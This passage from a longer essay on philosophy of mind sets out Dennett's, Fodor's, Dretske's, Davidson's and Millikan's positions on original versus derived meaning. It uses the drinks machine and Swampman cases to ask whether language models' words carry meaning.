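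Daniel Dennett denied that anyone's meaning is original. His *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988, first published in 1987) describes an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine enters a state that "means" there is a quarter. Sometimes a metal slug triggers the same state, and people say the machine has made a mistake. But the machine is a quarter detector, rather than a detector of quarters and slugs, only because of what its owners want it for.

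Suppose that someone ships the machine to Panama, whose quarter-balboas, minted from 1966 to 1984, had the same size, weight and metal as American quarters. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it can detect these coins, the same state now means that there is a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett says that if the machine arrived by accident, its response to the first coin means nothing, and the state acquires its new meaning when people start to use the machine for the new purpose.

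The philosopher Jerry Fodor dismissed such cases as irrelevant, because a drinks machine has only derived meaning anyway. Dennett answered with a story in which someone who wants to be frozen until 2401 builds a robot to carry and protect her capsule. She will be unconscious, so the robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and form alliances with other robots. It may even pursue goals that harm her. If artefacts have only derived meaning, the robot's plans are never really its own, however clever it becomes. But according to Richard Dawkins, human beings are also "survival machines", which natural selection built to carry genes. By the same rule, human meaning is derived as well.

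The analogy is imperfect because the frozen traveller has thoughts of her own, and so has meaning to lend to the robot. Natural selection, as Dennett himself insists, has no foresight and represents nothing, so it has no meaning to lend. It is more accurate to say that human meaning has a history than that it is borrowed. But this correction doesn't help Searle much. If a process that means nothing can produce creatures that mean something, then being produced by selection can't rule out meaning, and neither can being produced by an engineer.

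Fred Dretske, another philosopher on Searle's side of the dispute, accepted part of this. He told Dennett that people could in principle build an artefact that acquired original meaning through learning, but not one that had it from the start. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the learning period and what comes after it. Language models more or less have such a line, since developers usually fix the parameters before release. Dretske's theory therefore fits trained models better than it fits children, who never stop learning.

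Dennett's view removes the division between original and derived meaning, but it has consequences that many philosophers reject. If people are like the drinks machine, a thinker has no special authority about what her own thoughts mean. And when two accounts of a state's function are equally good, there is no further fact about which is right. For example, a frog snaps at flies, but also at lead pellets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a long argument over whether the signal in its brain means "food" or "something small, dark and moving". Dennett was content to leave such questions without an answer. People who feel certain that they mean rabbits, and not rabbit parts, will find it hard to accept that the same applies to their own thoughts.

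### A man made by lightning

Theories that base meaning on history, discussed earlier in connection with Coelho Mollo and Millière, have a famous test case. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. His body breaks up into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Yet Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and that he doesn't mean anything by the sounds he makes or have any thoughts.

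Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, agrees with Davidson's verdict on Swampman, and had described a similar double in 1984. Davidson's reason was that Swampman had never learned anything. Millikan also stresses that he has no evolutionary ancestors, so no part of him is *for* anything. If his brain makes good soup for cannibals, she writes, that is as much its function as thinking is. No fact determines whether he is using his brain correctly, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely.

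Most people find this very hard to believe, since Swampman's brain does everything Davidson's did and his friends would find him as witty as ever. The Stanford entry describes two kinds of reply. Some philosophers try to weaken the intuition, for example by pointing out that, according to the theory, Swampman lacks only mental states that can be true or false, and nothing physical or chemical. Others argue that the intuition doesn't refute the theory, just as being able to imagine water made of something else doesn't refute the claim that water is H2O.

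His sentences make the verdict a little easier to accept. If Swampman says "Madrid is the capital of Spain" on his first morning, no earlier use of "Madrid" has led to his, and his words match English only by accident, like the ants' trail. Unlike the ants, he can answer questions about what he has said. And if an individual's own learning is enough, he will really be able to recognise his neighbours by the end of the week, because he will have met them.

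The case separates the accounts of understanding from one another.

| What understanding requires | Swampman | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| The capacity for the right experiences | has it, if a physical duplicate is conscious | unknown |
| Coping with varied cases | copes as well as Davidson did | often copes, with odd gaps |
| Suitable internal organisation | has Davidson's | has some of it |
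| The causal powers of a brain | has them | lacks them, according to Searle |
| A history of learning or selection | has none | has one, through training |

A theory that bases meaning on history excludes no actual person, since everybody has ancestors and a childhood. But it implies that Swampman, Davidson's imagined duplicate of himself with no such history, would have no thoughts. It also doesn't rule out machines, because a trained model has a history of the relevant general kind, though philosophers dispute whether that history gives the model's states the right functions.

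Language models are in many ways Swampman's opposite. Swampman probably has experiences, but his words have no history, whereas a model's words descend from people who had been to Madrid, and the model may have no experience of producing them. Someone who wants to deny meaning to both can require history and consciousness together, a test that every ordinary speaker would pass. But the father who read the bedtime story without taking it in had only the words' history to rely on, and his daughter could still follow the story. The combined requirement may be right about what speakers themselves mean, but the father's words had meaning without meeting it.
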